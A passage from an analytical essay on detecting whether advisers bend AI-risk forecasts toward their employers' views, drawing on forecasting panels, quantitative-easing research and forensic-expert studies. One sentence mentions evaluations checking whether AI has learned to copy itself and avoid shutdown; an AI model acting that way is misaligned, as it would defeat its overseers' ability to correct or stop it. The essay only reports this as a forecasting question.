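The failure has continued. Murphy and colleagues found in 2025 that their panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Each of these famous mathematical problems carries a $1 million prize. In the summer of 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one by the end of the year. Mint's *AI is powerful enough to crack our hardest math problems* reported that OpenAI published a solution to one within months.

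Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters were the most wrong, AI experts also underestimated progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. A researcher who used superforecasters as the benchmark during that period would have measured a large β even for a company adviser who reported honestly and happened to be right.

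The second use of precursors doesn't depend on short-run skill predicting long-run beliefs, but the tournament wasn't designed to show whether advisers who bend their forecasts of precursors also bend their forecasts of catastrophes. If advisers bend less on questions that will soon resolve, as theories of reputation predict, a β estimated from precursors will be too low for catastrophes. The principal may also expect rapid progress but little danger, which would give an adviser reason to raise forecasts of capability and lower forecasts of harm.

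Precursors also do little to settle disagreement about the catastrophe itself. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics for the study *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The groups spent eight weeks looking for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

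### Which questions will yield data soon

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Murphy and colleagues described, regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters. The table gives the median expert's answers to some questions from two surveys between April and June 2026. The first row comes from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, and the last four come from its survey on major risks.

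| Question | Median expert forecast | When the answer comes |
|---|---|---|
| Longest software task, measured in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | End of 2026 |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2026 | $25 billion if AI progress is slow, $31 billion if rapid | Once a year |
| US, UK or EU restricts an AI system's initial release on safety grounds | 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030 | Whenever it happens |
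| AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 62% by 2050 | Whenever it happens |
| AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity by 2030 | 0.08% if AI progress is slow, 1% if rapid | 2030 |

Cybercrime losses are the most useful of these for measuring bending, because each year's figure shows the size and direction of a forecast's error. But they are only loosely related to a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. On the question about software tasks, the best measured result was 1.5 hours when the survey began. In May, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, already close to the year-end forecast.

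The major harm event is closer to what principals care about, but it will provide only one data point at first. The experts gave a one-in-four chance that the event, if it happened by 2050, would happen by 2031. Combined with the 62% chance of it happening by 2050, that implies a chance of about 15% by 2031. If 2031 passes without such an event, the evidence will favor a forecast of 8% over one of 15% by a factor of only 1.08. The catastrophe question will almost certainly resolve as another non-event in 2030.

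How a forecast resolves can also depend on the wording of the question. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count as restricting a release, because the models had already been released. Researchers need to set such rules before they know which advisers would benefit.

The panel's next survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covered benefits instead of catastrophes. The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

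### Forecasts conditional on scenarios

An adviser and a principal may disagree about the danger of AI only because they disagree about how fast it is improving. Conditional forecasts can separate the two disagreements. The adviser gives one estimate assuming slow progress and another assuming rapid progress. In LEAP's slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 is more than ten times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one, and five times as high for a catastrophe by 2050 or 2100.

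If an adviser's overall estimate falls after the principal changes but their conditional estimates stay the same, the adviser must now think rapid progress is less likely. Researchers can check that belief by 2030 without waiting for a catastrophe. If the conditional estimates fall, the adviser must now think a given level of AI is less dangerous, and researchers will have much less evidence to check that belief.

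Conditional forecasts are most useful when researchers will soon observe the condition. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI systems reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Suppose an adviser gives the same two figures, the capabilities then arrive, and the adviser reports 0.5% to a principal who dismisses the risk. The adviser may have since learned something else, such as that safeguards work better than expected, but has to say what it was.

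This method assumes that the adviser answered the conditional questions honestly, but little enforces that. Only one scenario will come true, so nobody will score the forecasts for the others. An adviser who is confident that progress will be slow can say whatever the principal wants to hear about rapid progress.

A conditional forecast also reflects what tends to accompany the condition, not just what the condition would cause. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a party that is likely to win an election if the economy is already bad. A forecaster could correctly expect a weak economy after that party's victory without thinking that the party would weaken it. Similarly, an adviser may expect more harm if a company delays its models, because companies tend to delay when they have found something alarming. A principal who opposes delays could mistake this forecast for support for their position,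 and a researcher could mistake it for bending toward the principal's view.

### Consistency between related forecasts

Some forecasts contradict one another whatever happens. A catastrophe by 2050 can't be less likely than the same catastrophe by 2030, and AI can't be more likely to cause a catastrophe than all causes together. An overall estimate must also be an average of the conditional ones, weighted by the probability of each scenario:

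P(catastrophe) = w × P(catastrophe if progress is rapid) + (1 − w) × P(catastrophe if it is slow)

where *w* is the probability of rapid progress and, for simplicity, there are only two scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the expert panel's overall estimates of an AI catastrophe as 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. Together with the conditional estimates, these imply values for *w* of 24%, 25% and 38%. The scenarios describe progress by 2030, so *w* should be the same for all three dates. The discrepancy may not be anyone's mistake, since a panel's medians can come from different people and some futures lie between slow and rapid, but a researcher can make the same check on one adviser's answers.

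To test for bending, the researcher compares the overall risk, which the principal will notice, with the estimates that imply it. For example, an adviser might accept the panel's conditional estimates for 2030 but give a dismissive principal an overall risk of 0.1%. That figure is consistent with the estimates only if the chance of rapid progress is about 2%. If the adviser elsewhere puts that chance at 24%, the overall risk should be 0.3%, and the reported figure has moved toward the principal's view.

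This method assumes that an honest adviser would be consistent, but people often aren't. There may also be a principled reason for inconsistency. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, sceptics were less willing than concerned participants to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps. Such a sceptic might accept each step and still distrust the final number. Inconsistency would suggest bending if its direction changed with the principal, with headline numbers too low under dismissive principals and too high under alarmed ones.

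A careful adviser can also slant every number consistently. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, dealt with a similar limitation when they used language models in place of a panel of risk experts. They had no outcomes to check the estimates against, so they looked for conditions that good estimates must meet: calibration on related questions with known answers, sensitivity to evidence, and agreement with human experts. Such checks can identify suspect estimates but can't rule out bias in those that pass.

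### Revisions without news

An adviser who expects to lower an estimate next month should lower it today, so nobody should be able to use what an honest adviser already knows to predict the direction of the next revision. The economist William Nordhaus tested for this in 1987 by checking whether one revision of a forecast predicts the next. The test is attractive for forecasts of catastrophes because it doesn't require knowing whether the event happened.

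*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) develops a related test. It defines movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Suppose someone watches two coin tosses and estimates the chance of two heads, starting from 25%. If the first toss is tails, the estimate drops to 0% and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, the estimate rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a movement of 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

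Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found 20% more movement than there should have been. People with no principal to please also fail the test, so researchers can't treat failure alone as a sign of bending. The test is also hard to use for rare events, because Augenblick and Rabin recommend it only when total movement is at least 3. A forecast that starts at 1% has an expected movement of only 0.0099, so researchers would need about 300 such forecasts, each followed until its outcome was known.

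They mention in a footnote that a variant could detect drift toward a fixed point and would probably work better for motivated beliefs. For an adviser, the fixed point is the principal's view. Suppose an adviser who believes 3% joins a principal who has long publicly estimated 0.5%. Over the next three quarters the adviser reports 2.5%, 2% and 1.5%, while comparable outsiders stay at 3%. The principal's opinion was already public before the move, so an honest estimate of 3% already took it into account. Testing for drift therefore has an advantage over comparing the two parties' positions, because it excludes honest deference to the principal's published view.

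Inside information is harder to rule out as an explanation. An adviser may have lowered a risk estimate after joining because confidential test results were reassuring. But an adviser who expected reassuring results should have lowered the estimate before seeing them. Across many advisers who join different principals, inside information should therefore move honest estimates toward the principal's view about as often as away from it. Ten advisers who join the same company and read the same results provide little more evidence than one adviser would.

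The test also misses bending that never changes. With a constant β and a principal whose view stays the same, each revision is

Δr = (1 − β) × Δm

An honest estimate changes unpredictably. If an adviser's reported estimate always moves by a fixed fraction of each change in the honest one, its changes are unpredictable too. An adviser who bent fully toward the principal's view on the first day and stayed that way will therefore pass every later check for predictable changes. To detect this bias, researchers need a forecast from before the adviser joined, or a date on which the principal's view changed.

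An honest adviser can also appear to bend for other reasons. If an adviser carelessly reports too high a number, the next revision will probably be downward, and so toward any principal with a lower estimate. Measuring the gap between adviser and principal from a report earlier than the one being revised reduces this error. Forecasts of whether an event will happen by a fixed date can also fall simply because time passes. If a 1% risk is spread evenly over five years and the first year passes safely, about 0.8% remains, so an honest adviser seems to drift toward a dismissive principal. Asking about the next five years each time avoids this.

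Psychology can also make revisions predictable. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. An adviser who gets strong evidence of danger may therefore raise an estimate in several small steps, as would an adviser who was gradually giving in to an alarmed principal.

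Forecasts from comparable people who don't advise the same principal can show how much revision is normal. LEAP asked its panel in the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026 how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 stands for a technology like electricity and 9 for one like agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. An adviser who joined an alarmed principal during those months and raised their rating by 0.2 would have revised it no more than the average expert did.

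### Scoring against other forecasters

Principals can also reward advisers for predicting other forecasters' answers. The tournament used this technique, called reciprocal scoring, because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. It works only if the other forecasters are skilled and honest, and if working out the truth is the best way to predict their answers.

An adviser can be paid according to how close its forecast is to a sealed one by outsiders who don't know the principal's view. The main attraction is that the principal's view then helps the adviser only so far as it carries information about the risk. But an adviser with good evidence that the outsiders lack would lose money by using it, and an adviser who knows what outsiders usually say can copy them.

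A forecast of other people's opinions can also be mistaken for a forecast of the event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* needed a correction because of an error involving a question that depended on the panellists' own later judgement. The panel's more recent question about artificial general intelligence has a similar form. The median expert gave an 80% chance that before 2100 more than half of the panellists will agree that it exists, which is not quite the same as an 80% chance that it will exist by then.

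The choice of outside forecasters can determine the result. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who thought that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. They put the chance at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). LEAP's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. Much of the difference comes from definitions, since the MIT survey counted more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts" as catastrophic. Definitions probably don't explain all of it, because LEAP's forecasts imply only about a 15% chance by 2031 of any event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage.

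Language models' forecasts give researchers a benchmark that they can update every day. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard that takes the median of four leading models' forecasts. The median probability of an AI catastrophe was 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by the end of 2050, three times the human experts' 2% for 2050. If an adviser reports 4% for 2050 to an alarmed principal, that estimate is closer to the principal's view than the experts' figure but further from it than the models' figure, so the choice of benchmark determines which way the adviser appears to have bent. The four models also come from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the principals whose advisers researchers would most like to test. At launch, their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

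## Comparing affiliated experts with independent ones

Researchers can ask advisers and experts with no tie to the principal to forecast the same event, in the same words and at the same time, and then compare their answers. They don't have to wait for an outcome, so the method works even for events that may never happen. It also needs far less data than checking forecasts against outcomes.

Suppose an adviser's forecasts are on average five points below those of independent experts, and the difference varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 80% power and a 5% significance level, as before, researchers can detect the gap with about

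n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 10²/5² ≈ 32

questions. Detecting the same shift from outcomes took about 660. An event with a 30% chance either happens or doesn't, so outcomes vary around an accurate forecast with a standard deviation of 46 points. Two informed people's forecasts of the same event are usually much closer together than that. The 10 points is an assumption, though, and the answer depends heavily on it. With a standard deviation of 20 points researchers would need 126 questions, and with 5 points only eight.

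In exchange, researchers have to trust the benchmark. If *b* is the independent experts' forecast, the gap is

r − b = β(P − m) + (m − b)

The term β(P − m) is the bending. The term m − b covers every other reason for the adviser to differ from outsiders, such as inside information, different training, honest deference or the outsiders' mistakes. Asking more questions reduces the random variation in the gap but doesn't remove a consistent difference between m and b. If a company's advisers know that a safeguard works and outsiders don't, 32 questions may show a clear five-point gap even though every adviser reported honestly.

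Comparing advisers whose principals hold opposing views makes errors in the benchmark matter less. Suppose two advisers both honestly believe 30% and have a β of 0.25, but the benchmark is mistakenly set at 35%. The adviser whose principal believes 10% reports 25%, and the adviser whose principal believes 50% reports 35%. Measured against the benchmark, the first appears to have a β of 0.4 and the second a β of 0. Dividing the 10-point difference between their reports by the 40-point difference between their principals' views gives the correct value of 0.25. This comparison still assumes that the two advisers would have agreed if neither had a principal.

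### Central bankers and academics on quantitative easing

Economists have used this approach to study quantitative easing (QE), in which a central bank buys large amounts of bonds and other assets to stimulate the economy. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the purchases, so no outcome can prove how well they worked. Central banks also employ many of the researchers who evaluate the policy.

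*Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) collected 54 papers on how quantitative easing (QE) affected output or prices in the United States, Britain and the euro area. It converted each estimate to the effect of purchases worth 1% of GDP to make them comparable. Central banks employed about 60% of the papers' authors.

| Result | Papers with a central bank author | Papers without one |
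|---|---|---|
| Peak effect on output, average | 0.28% | 0.11% |
| Peak effect on output, median | 0.18% | 0.10% |
| Peak effect on prices, average | 0.24% | 0.05% |
| Peak effect on prices, median | 0.15% | 0.04% |
| Share reporting a statistically significant effect on output | 100% | 50% |

After controlling for the country, the number of authors and the authors' experience, they found that a paper written entirely by central bankers reported a peak effect on output 0.15 percentage points larger than a paper written entirely by academics. The average effect across all papers was 0.24%. For prices, the gap was 0.20 percentage points. The gap was usually larger for papers written only by central bankers than for papers they wrote with academics. Differences in quality don't seem to explain the gap, which stayed about the same when the researchers looked only at published papers.

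The researchers also scored the wording of each abstract by taking the share of adjectives that were positive about QE, such as "sizable", and subtracting the share that were negative, such as "negligible". Central bankers' abstracts scored 0.85 standard deviations higher. Most of that difference remained when the researchers compared papers that reported equally large effects on output, though the evidence was weaker when they matched papers on inflation effects. They found no significant difference in the papers' conclusions, or in the abstracts when they used two existing word lists, one for general use and one for company financial reports. Still, an adviser could give an unbiased estimate but describe it in biased language. A study of AI risk could check whether company advisers and outsiders use different words for the same probability.

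Fabo and colleagues also followed the careers of 27 central bank researchers, across 33 author-paper pairs. When a paper's estimated effect on output was one standard deviation larger, its author's next career change was better by about 0.6 of a rank, roughly half the step from Economist to Senior Economist. Estimated effects on inflation showed no such relationship. The sample excluded people who had moved to other kinds of employer or had no recorded career change within five years. When Fabo and colleagues added those with no recorded change, the result for output was no longer significant. Researchers who believe in their bank's policies may also work harder, which could earn them promotion whatever they find.

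The team surveyed heads of research at 54 central banks to learn how managers might influence research, and 24 replied. Management reviewed every paper before release at nine of the 24 banks and assigned topics at least sometimes at 17. The head of research approved every paper at 16, and the bank's board was involved at least sometimes at eight. Managers therefore have an opportunity to influence findings, but their reviews may only improve the drafts. The banks that replied overlapped only modestly with those whose researchers wrote the 54 papers.

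Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, is the closest example of an opposed principal, because its leaders publicly criticised QE. Its researchers' estimates of QE's total peak effect on output were on average 0.88 percentage points below academics' estimates, while those from other euro-area central banks were 0.44 points above. Bending would produce this pattern, but only two Bundesbank papers estimated the effect on output, and the difference was not significant under the study's preferred test. There was also no sign that central bankers assessed their own bank's programme more favourably than other banks', although few papers covered more than one country.

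### The dispute over extreme estimates

In *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, Weale and Wieladek (2022) reproduced these results and then challenged them. They disclosed that the sample included their own work, some of it published while they were at the Bank of England. They argued that a few extreme estimates drove the gap. Ordinary regression minimises squared errors, so an estimate five times as far from the fitted line counts 25 times as much. Median regression minimises absolute errors, which makes it less sensitive to such estimates. An "MS" regression goes further and gives very little weight to results far from the rest.

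The table shows the estimated gap in peak effects, in percentage points, between papers written entirely by central bankers and those written entirely by academics. The p-value is the chance of finding a gap at least this large in either direction if there were no real difference.

| Method | Output | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.15 (p = 0.06) | 0.20 (p = 0.01) |
| Ordinary regression without the most extreme estimates | 0.10 (p = 0.08) | 0.15 (p = 0.004) |
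| Median regression | 0.04 (p = 0.59) | 0.07 (p = 0.38) |
| MS regression | 0.00 (p = 1.00) | 0.04 (p = 0.72) |

The difference in tone held up under all of these methods. The career result stayed the same size but became less certain. A different way of resampling the data raised the p-value for the main estimate from 0.02 to 0.10.

In a reply also called *Fifty Shades of QE*, Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2023) argued that researchers should give extreme results less weight only if there is reason to distrust those results. The five papers that reported the largest peak effects on output had all appeared in academic journals and averaged more than 200 citations. In speeches, leaders of the Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and the Bank of England had cited some of the papers with large estimates. The researchers also estimated the gap at 152 points in the distribution of results,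 from the lowest estimates to the highest. It was positive at 151 of them, though mostly not significant, and tended to be larger among the highest estimates.

Citations in central bankers' speeches are poor evidence that an estimate isn't bent, since a principal is likely to quote research that makes its policy look good. The 151 positive results also overlap heavily, because they come from the same few dozen papers. But Fabo and colleagues are right that extreme results may matter here. If a few researchers bend a great deal and most don't bend at all, the bent papers will look like outliers, and a method that gives outliers less weight will hide the bending. But if the extreme estimates are just unusual, ordinary regression will give them too much weight.

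The evidence that central bankers write more favourable abstracts is therefore fairly strong. They also report larger effects on average, but a handful of papers account for much of that gap, and the typical central bank paper may differ little from the typical academic one. Neither side has shown that central bankers bend their assessments toward their employers' views. People who believe in the policies being studied may choose to work at central banks, and Fabo and colleagues acknowledge that the academics could be further from the truth.

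### AI forecasts by employer

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) provide the closest comparison for AI in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Most of their results combine the company employees and policy researchers as "AI experts". The table gives median forecasts of annual US economic growth. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030.

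| Group | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The groups agreed closely about the next few years. They differed most about growth two decades after rapid progress in AI, which is also the hardest of these forecasts to check. Even so, Karger and colleagues found much more disagreement within the groups than between them. For example, economists gave slow AI progress an average probability of 39% and superforecasters gave it 45%, but the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 16.5% to 60%.

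These results count against a very large effect of employment on forecasts of this kind, but they could easily hide a moderate one. The range among AI experts implies a standard deviation of about 32 points. With that much variation, a comparison of 27 company employees with 69 economists on a single question can reliably detect only a gap of about

2.8 × 32 × √(1/27 + 1/69) ≈ 20 points

Detecting a five-point gap would take about 640 people in each group. The figure of 32 questions applies to the gap between one adviser and a fixed benchmark. To learn whether an employer caused such a gap, researchers have to compare many people, whose outlooks differ for other reasons too.

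Combining AI company staff and policy researchers into one group could also hide bending. A policy researcher's principal may be more alarmed than an AI company about one question and less alarmed about another. If company staff shade a forecast down by five points and policy researchers shade it up by five, the combined group will look unbiased.

The participants were also answering outside researchers rather than their employers. Someone who deliberately softens a risk assessment for an employer has little reason to do so in an academic survey, so the survey may record something close to their honest estimate, though it would still pick up unconscious bending. Researchers could ask a company's advisers for private forecasts and compare them with the assessments the same people give their employer. Training or outlook would be a less likely explanation for a difference between one adviser's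 two answers than for a difference between two people.

Experts' attitudes to AI risk seem to vary more with their specialty than with whether they work in industry. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, who rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average rating for the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI was 3.57 among industry staff, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among safety researchers. Industry staff were slightly more doubtful than academics that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI (2.71 against 2.93), and safety researchers were much more doubtful than either group (1.29). Industry staff were also the least inclined to call safety work a waste of time.

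But Field's groups are a poor guide to the influence of employers. The survey asked what people were working on, and a safety researcher may work for an AI company. The groups were also tiny. The averages suggest that only seven safety researchers and 14 industry staff answered these questions, because they are all multiples of one seventh and one fourteenth respectively. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge. People who already worried about AI probably chose that programme, so their answers can't show whether it changed their minds.

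In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an MIT study, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed a larger group of 272 experts on 24 types of AI risk. The experts came from universities, companies, governments and civil society, but the article combines their answers instead of comparing them by employer. The researchers have published their data, so others could make the comparison if the files record each expert's employer.

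A comparison of affiliated and independent experts should use the first of the survey's three rounds. In a Delphi study, participants see a summary of everyone's answers after each round and can revise their own. This exposes misunderstandings, but it also shows affiliated experts the benchmark before they answer again. If company employees started 10 points below everyone else and moved halfway toward the average, the final round would show a gap of only about 5 points. Small samples would also be a problem, because experts rated only the risks they knew about, and some risks had as few as 34 raters.

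### Company leaders and the expert panel

AI company leaders differ from independent experts much more than the groups of experts in these surveys differ from one another. Karger and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. In their survey, the median respondent in every group, including AI company employees, expected only a small fall in the share of people working or looking for work, in line with demographic change. Murphy and colleagues' panel also expected much less progress than leaders who predict imminent superintelligence.

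This gap between leaders and independent experts makes bending easier to measure, because a mistake in the benchmark distorts β less when the principal's view is far from it. Researchers should therefore start with questions where the gap is large, such as the speed of progress. The gap doesn't show that any adviser bent, because the leaders are principals. Nor does it show that the leaders are wrong, since their forecasts of recent AI progress were more accurate than most experts'.

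The survey of economic forecasts can't provide an estimate of β, because its AI experts worked for many different principals. Suppose they had all worked for a single principal who expected 10% growth in the 2040s after rapid progress, and the economists' 3.5% was the honest estimate. The AI experts' 5.3% would then imply a β of about 0.28. But if the experts honestly expected 5.3% because they knew more about the technology, β would be zero.

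### Who pays for the benchmark

Independent panels have principals too. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which also funds work on AI risk, paid for the survey by Karger and colleagues. If the panel bent its estimates toward the views of a funder alarmed about AI risk, an honest company adviser would seem too reassuring by comparison.

Nothing in the survey suggests that participants bent their answers toward a funder's views. Their growth forecasts stayed close to historical trends, which a funder alarmed about AI would be unlikely to expect. But a funder can affect a benchmark without influencing anyone's answers, through the questions it supports and the experts its grantees can reach. The researchers invited 4,866 experts, and 147 (about 3%) completed the survey. They adjusted the economists' results for experience and region, but couldn't adjust for how worried the experts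 who didn't complete the survey were about AI.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the panel study by Saeri and colleagues and reviewed its design, though the researchers state that the bank didn't influence the analysis. They also warn that experts who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. The fellowship that funded Field's survey also supplied most of the safety researchers who took part in it.

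Using several benchmarks would show how far a finding depends on any one panel. For example, AI experts' median growth forecast for 2025–2029 matches those of economists and superforecasters. But the typical medium-run forecast from government agencies and private forecasters is 2.0%, which makes all three groups look half a percentage point too optimistic. An analyst who used only the 2.0% figure might have blamed AI companies for an opinion that people with no ties to them share.

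Adding benchmarks also reduces error, provided their errors differ. Suppose each panel's average forecast is typically six points from what a well-informed adviser would honestly say. Averaging four panels with unrelated errors reduces the typical error to three points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, because the panels recruit similar people who read the same reports, it falls only to about 4.7 points. The random error left after 32 questions is 10/√32, or about 1.8 points. Once researchers have a few dozen questions, improving the set of benchmarks therefore reduces error more than adding questions does.

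Comparing panels with different funders helps only if the funders lead to different errors. The Forecasting Research Institute runs Murphy and colleagues' panel, and several of its staff worked on the survey of economic forecasts, so the two are not fully independent even where their participants differ. The panels must also answer identical questions. The MIT survey and Murphy and colleagues' panel defined a catastrophe very differently, so a gap between their results is little evidence of their funders' influence.

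If the panels answer matching questions, their disagreement would give analysts a useful range for judging an adviser's estimate. Suppose a panel with an alarmed funder puts some risk at 20% and a panel funded by AI companies puts it at 10%. If a company adviser reports 12%, which is within that range, the analyst has little basis for calling the report bent. An estimate of 4% would be below even the industry-funded panel's, and the funders' views can't easily explain that gap, though the adviser may know something that neither panel does.

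## Separating bending from selection and mutual influence

An adviser whose estimate falls outside the range of every independent panel may have bent toward the principal's view. But the principal may have hired the adviser because of that estimate, or adopted it after hearing the adviser's case, or the two may have reacted to the same news. Economists call this problem endogeneity, which arises when something besides the effect under study connects a variable to the outcome.

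The definition of bending can be rearranged as r = (1 − β)m + βP. If researchers plot many advisers' reports against their principals' views, the slope of the fitted line is on average

observed slope = β + (1 − β)λ

where λ is how many points honest estimates rise for each point in the principal's view. With a β of 0.25 and a λ of 0.4, the slope is 0.55. Advisers who never bend would produce the same slope if λ were 0.55. Adding more advisers makes the slope more precise but doesn't show which explanation is right. Assigning principals at random would make λ zero. Where researchers can't do that, they have to deal with each source of the connection separately.

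### Sorting

American death-penalty cases provide some evidence that experts choose whom to work for according to their existing views. The prosecution, the defence or the court may ask a psychologist to assess the defendant. In *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, Neal (2016) posted questionnaires to 962 forensic psychologists and analysed answers from 206 who worked in places with the death penalty. These 206 rated their agreement with 15 statements about the death penalty from 1 to 9, where higher scores meant more support for it, and said whose requests they would accept.

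| Would work for | Number | Average support for the death penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | 140 | 3.33 |
| None of them | 42 | 2.69 |
| The defence, or the defence and the court | 18 | 2.04 |
| The court only | 6 | 3.24 |
| The prosecution, or the prosecution and the court | 0 | – |

Each extra point of support multiplied the odds that an expert would accept work from anyone, rather than refuse only the prosecution, by 3.45 (95% confidence interval 1.82 to 6.52). Prior opinions therefore predicted whom these experts would work for, but the selection was one-sided, since none would work for the prosecution and refuse the defence.

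The effect on court evidence depends on whom the lawyers hire. If each side chose at random among the psychologists willing to work for it, the defence's experts would average 3.18 and the prosecution's 3.33, a gap of about an eighth of a standard deviation. If the 18 who would refuse to work for the prosecution did half of the defence's work, the gap would be about half a standard deviation. The survey can't settle this because psychologists reported what they would do, not which cases they had taken. It also didn't test whether their opinions changed their assessments.

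The 42 who refused all such work were more opposed to the death penalty than those who would accept some. Something similar could happen in AI. If the most worried researchers won't work for any AI company, a company that hires at random from its applicants will still get advisers who are less worried than the field as a whole.

Principals select advisers too. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It attributes the decision partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. The Commerce Department gave a milder account, saying it had chosen to go in a different direction (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). If Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, was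 less worried about AI than Burns, the centre's leadership moved toward the administration's view without anyone changing their estimate of the risk.

Principals don't always choose people who agree with them. In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024) estimated the hawkishness of officials under Cold War presidents from their biographies. Differences between administrations accounted for only about 4% to 18% of the variation, and the rest was among people who served the same president. In *Foreign Policy Appointments*, Malis (2023) examined 51 democracies between 1966 and 2018 and found that leaders from dovish parties were more likely than leaders from hawkish ones to appoint defence ministers from outside their own party. In his model, a hawkish adviser can help a dovish leader deter foreign aggression, and an independent one can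 vouch for the leader to voters.

An AI company might hire a known critic for a similar reason, to make its safety claims more credible. This kind of sorting makes λ negative and hides bending. If λ is −0.2, a β of 0.25 produces a slope of only 0.10.

### Advisers who change principal

Researchers can separate sorting from bending by following switchers, who are advisers observed under two principals with different views. Suppose advisers to alarmed principals report an average risk of 40%, advisers to dismissive ones report 20%, and switchers change their reports by an average of 4 points toward the new principal's view. The other 16 points of the gap come from differences between advisers that persist when they change principals, so at most about a fifth of the gap looks like bending.

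The 4-point effect should exclude changes that would have happened without a switch. If advisers who kept the same principal raised their estimates by 3 points over the period, a 4-point effect means that advisers who switched to alarmed principals raised theirs by 7 points and those who switched to dismissive ones lowered theirs by 1.

β is the change in the report divided by the change in the principal's view, so a fifth of the gap between reports is not the same as a β of 0.2. If that fifth is 4 points and the two kinds of principal hold views 40 points apart, β is 4/40 = 0.1.

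The fifth is a maximum because some of the movement may be honest, as when a new employer shows the adviser confidential test results. But it is a maximum only if advisers lose the old principal's influence when they leave. Someone who absorbed a dismissive employer's outlook over ten years might keep it after moving, and the comparison would count all of that influence as sorting.

The method also assumes that a change of mind didn't cause the move. People who leave a company over a disagreement, as Tom Cunningham reportedly left OpenAI, may already have been growing more worried and might have reported higher risks wherever they worked next. Researchers can test this with forecasts made before the move. The table shows two hypothetical advisers who leave a dismissive principal for an alarmed one, with the average change among other advisers already subtracted.

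| | 12 months before | 6 months before | At the move | 6 months after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves, then raises the estimate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 24% |
| Raises the estimate, then moves | 20% | 22% | 24% | 24% |

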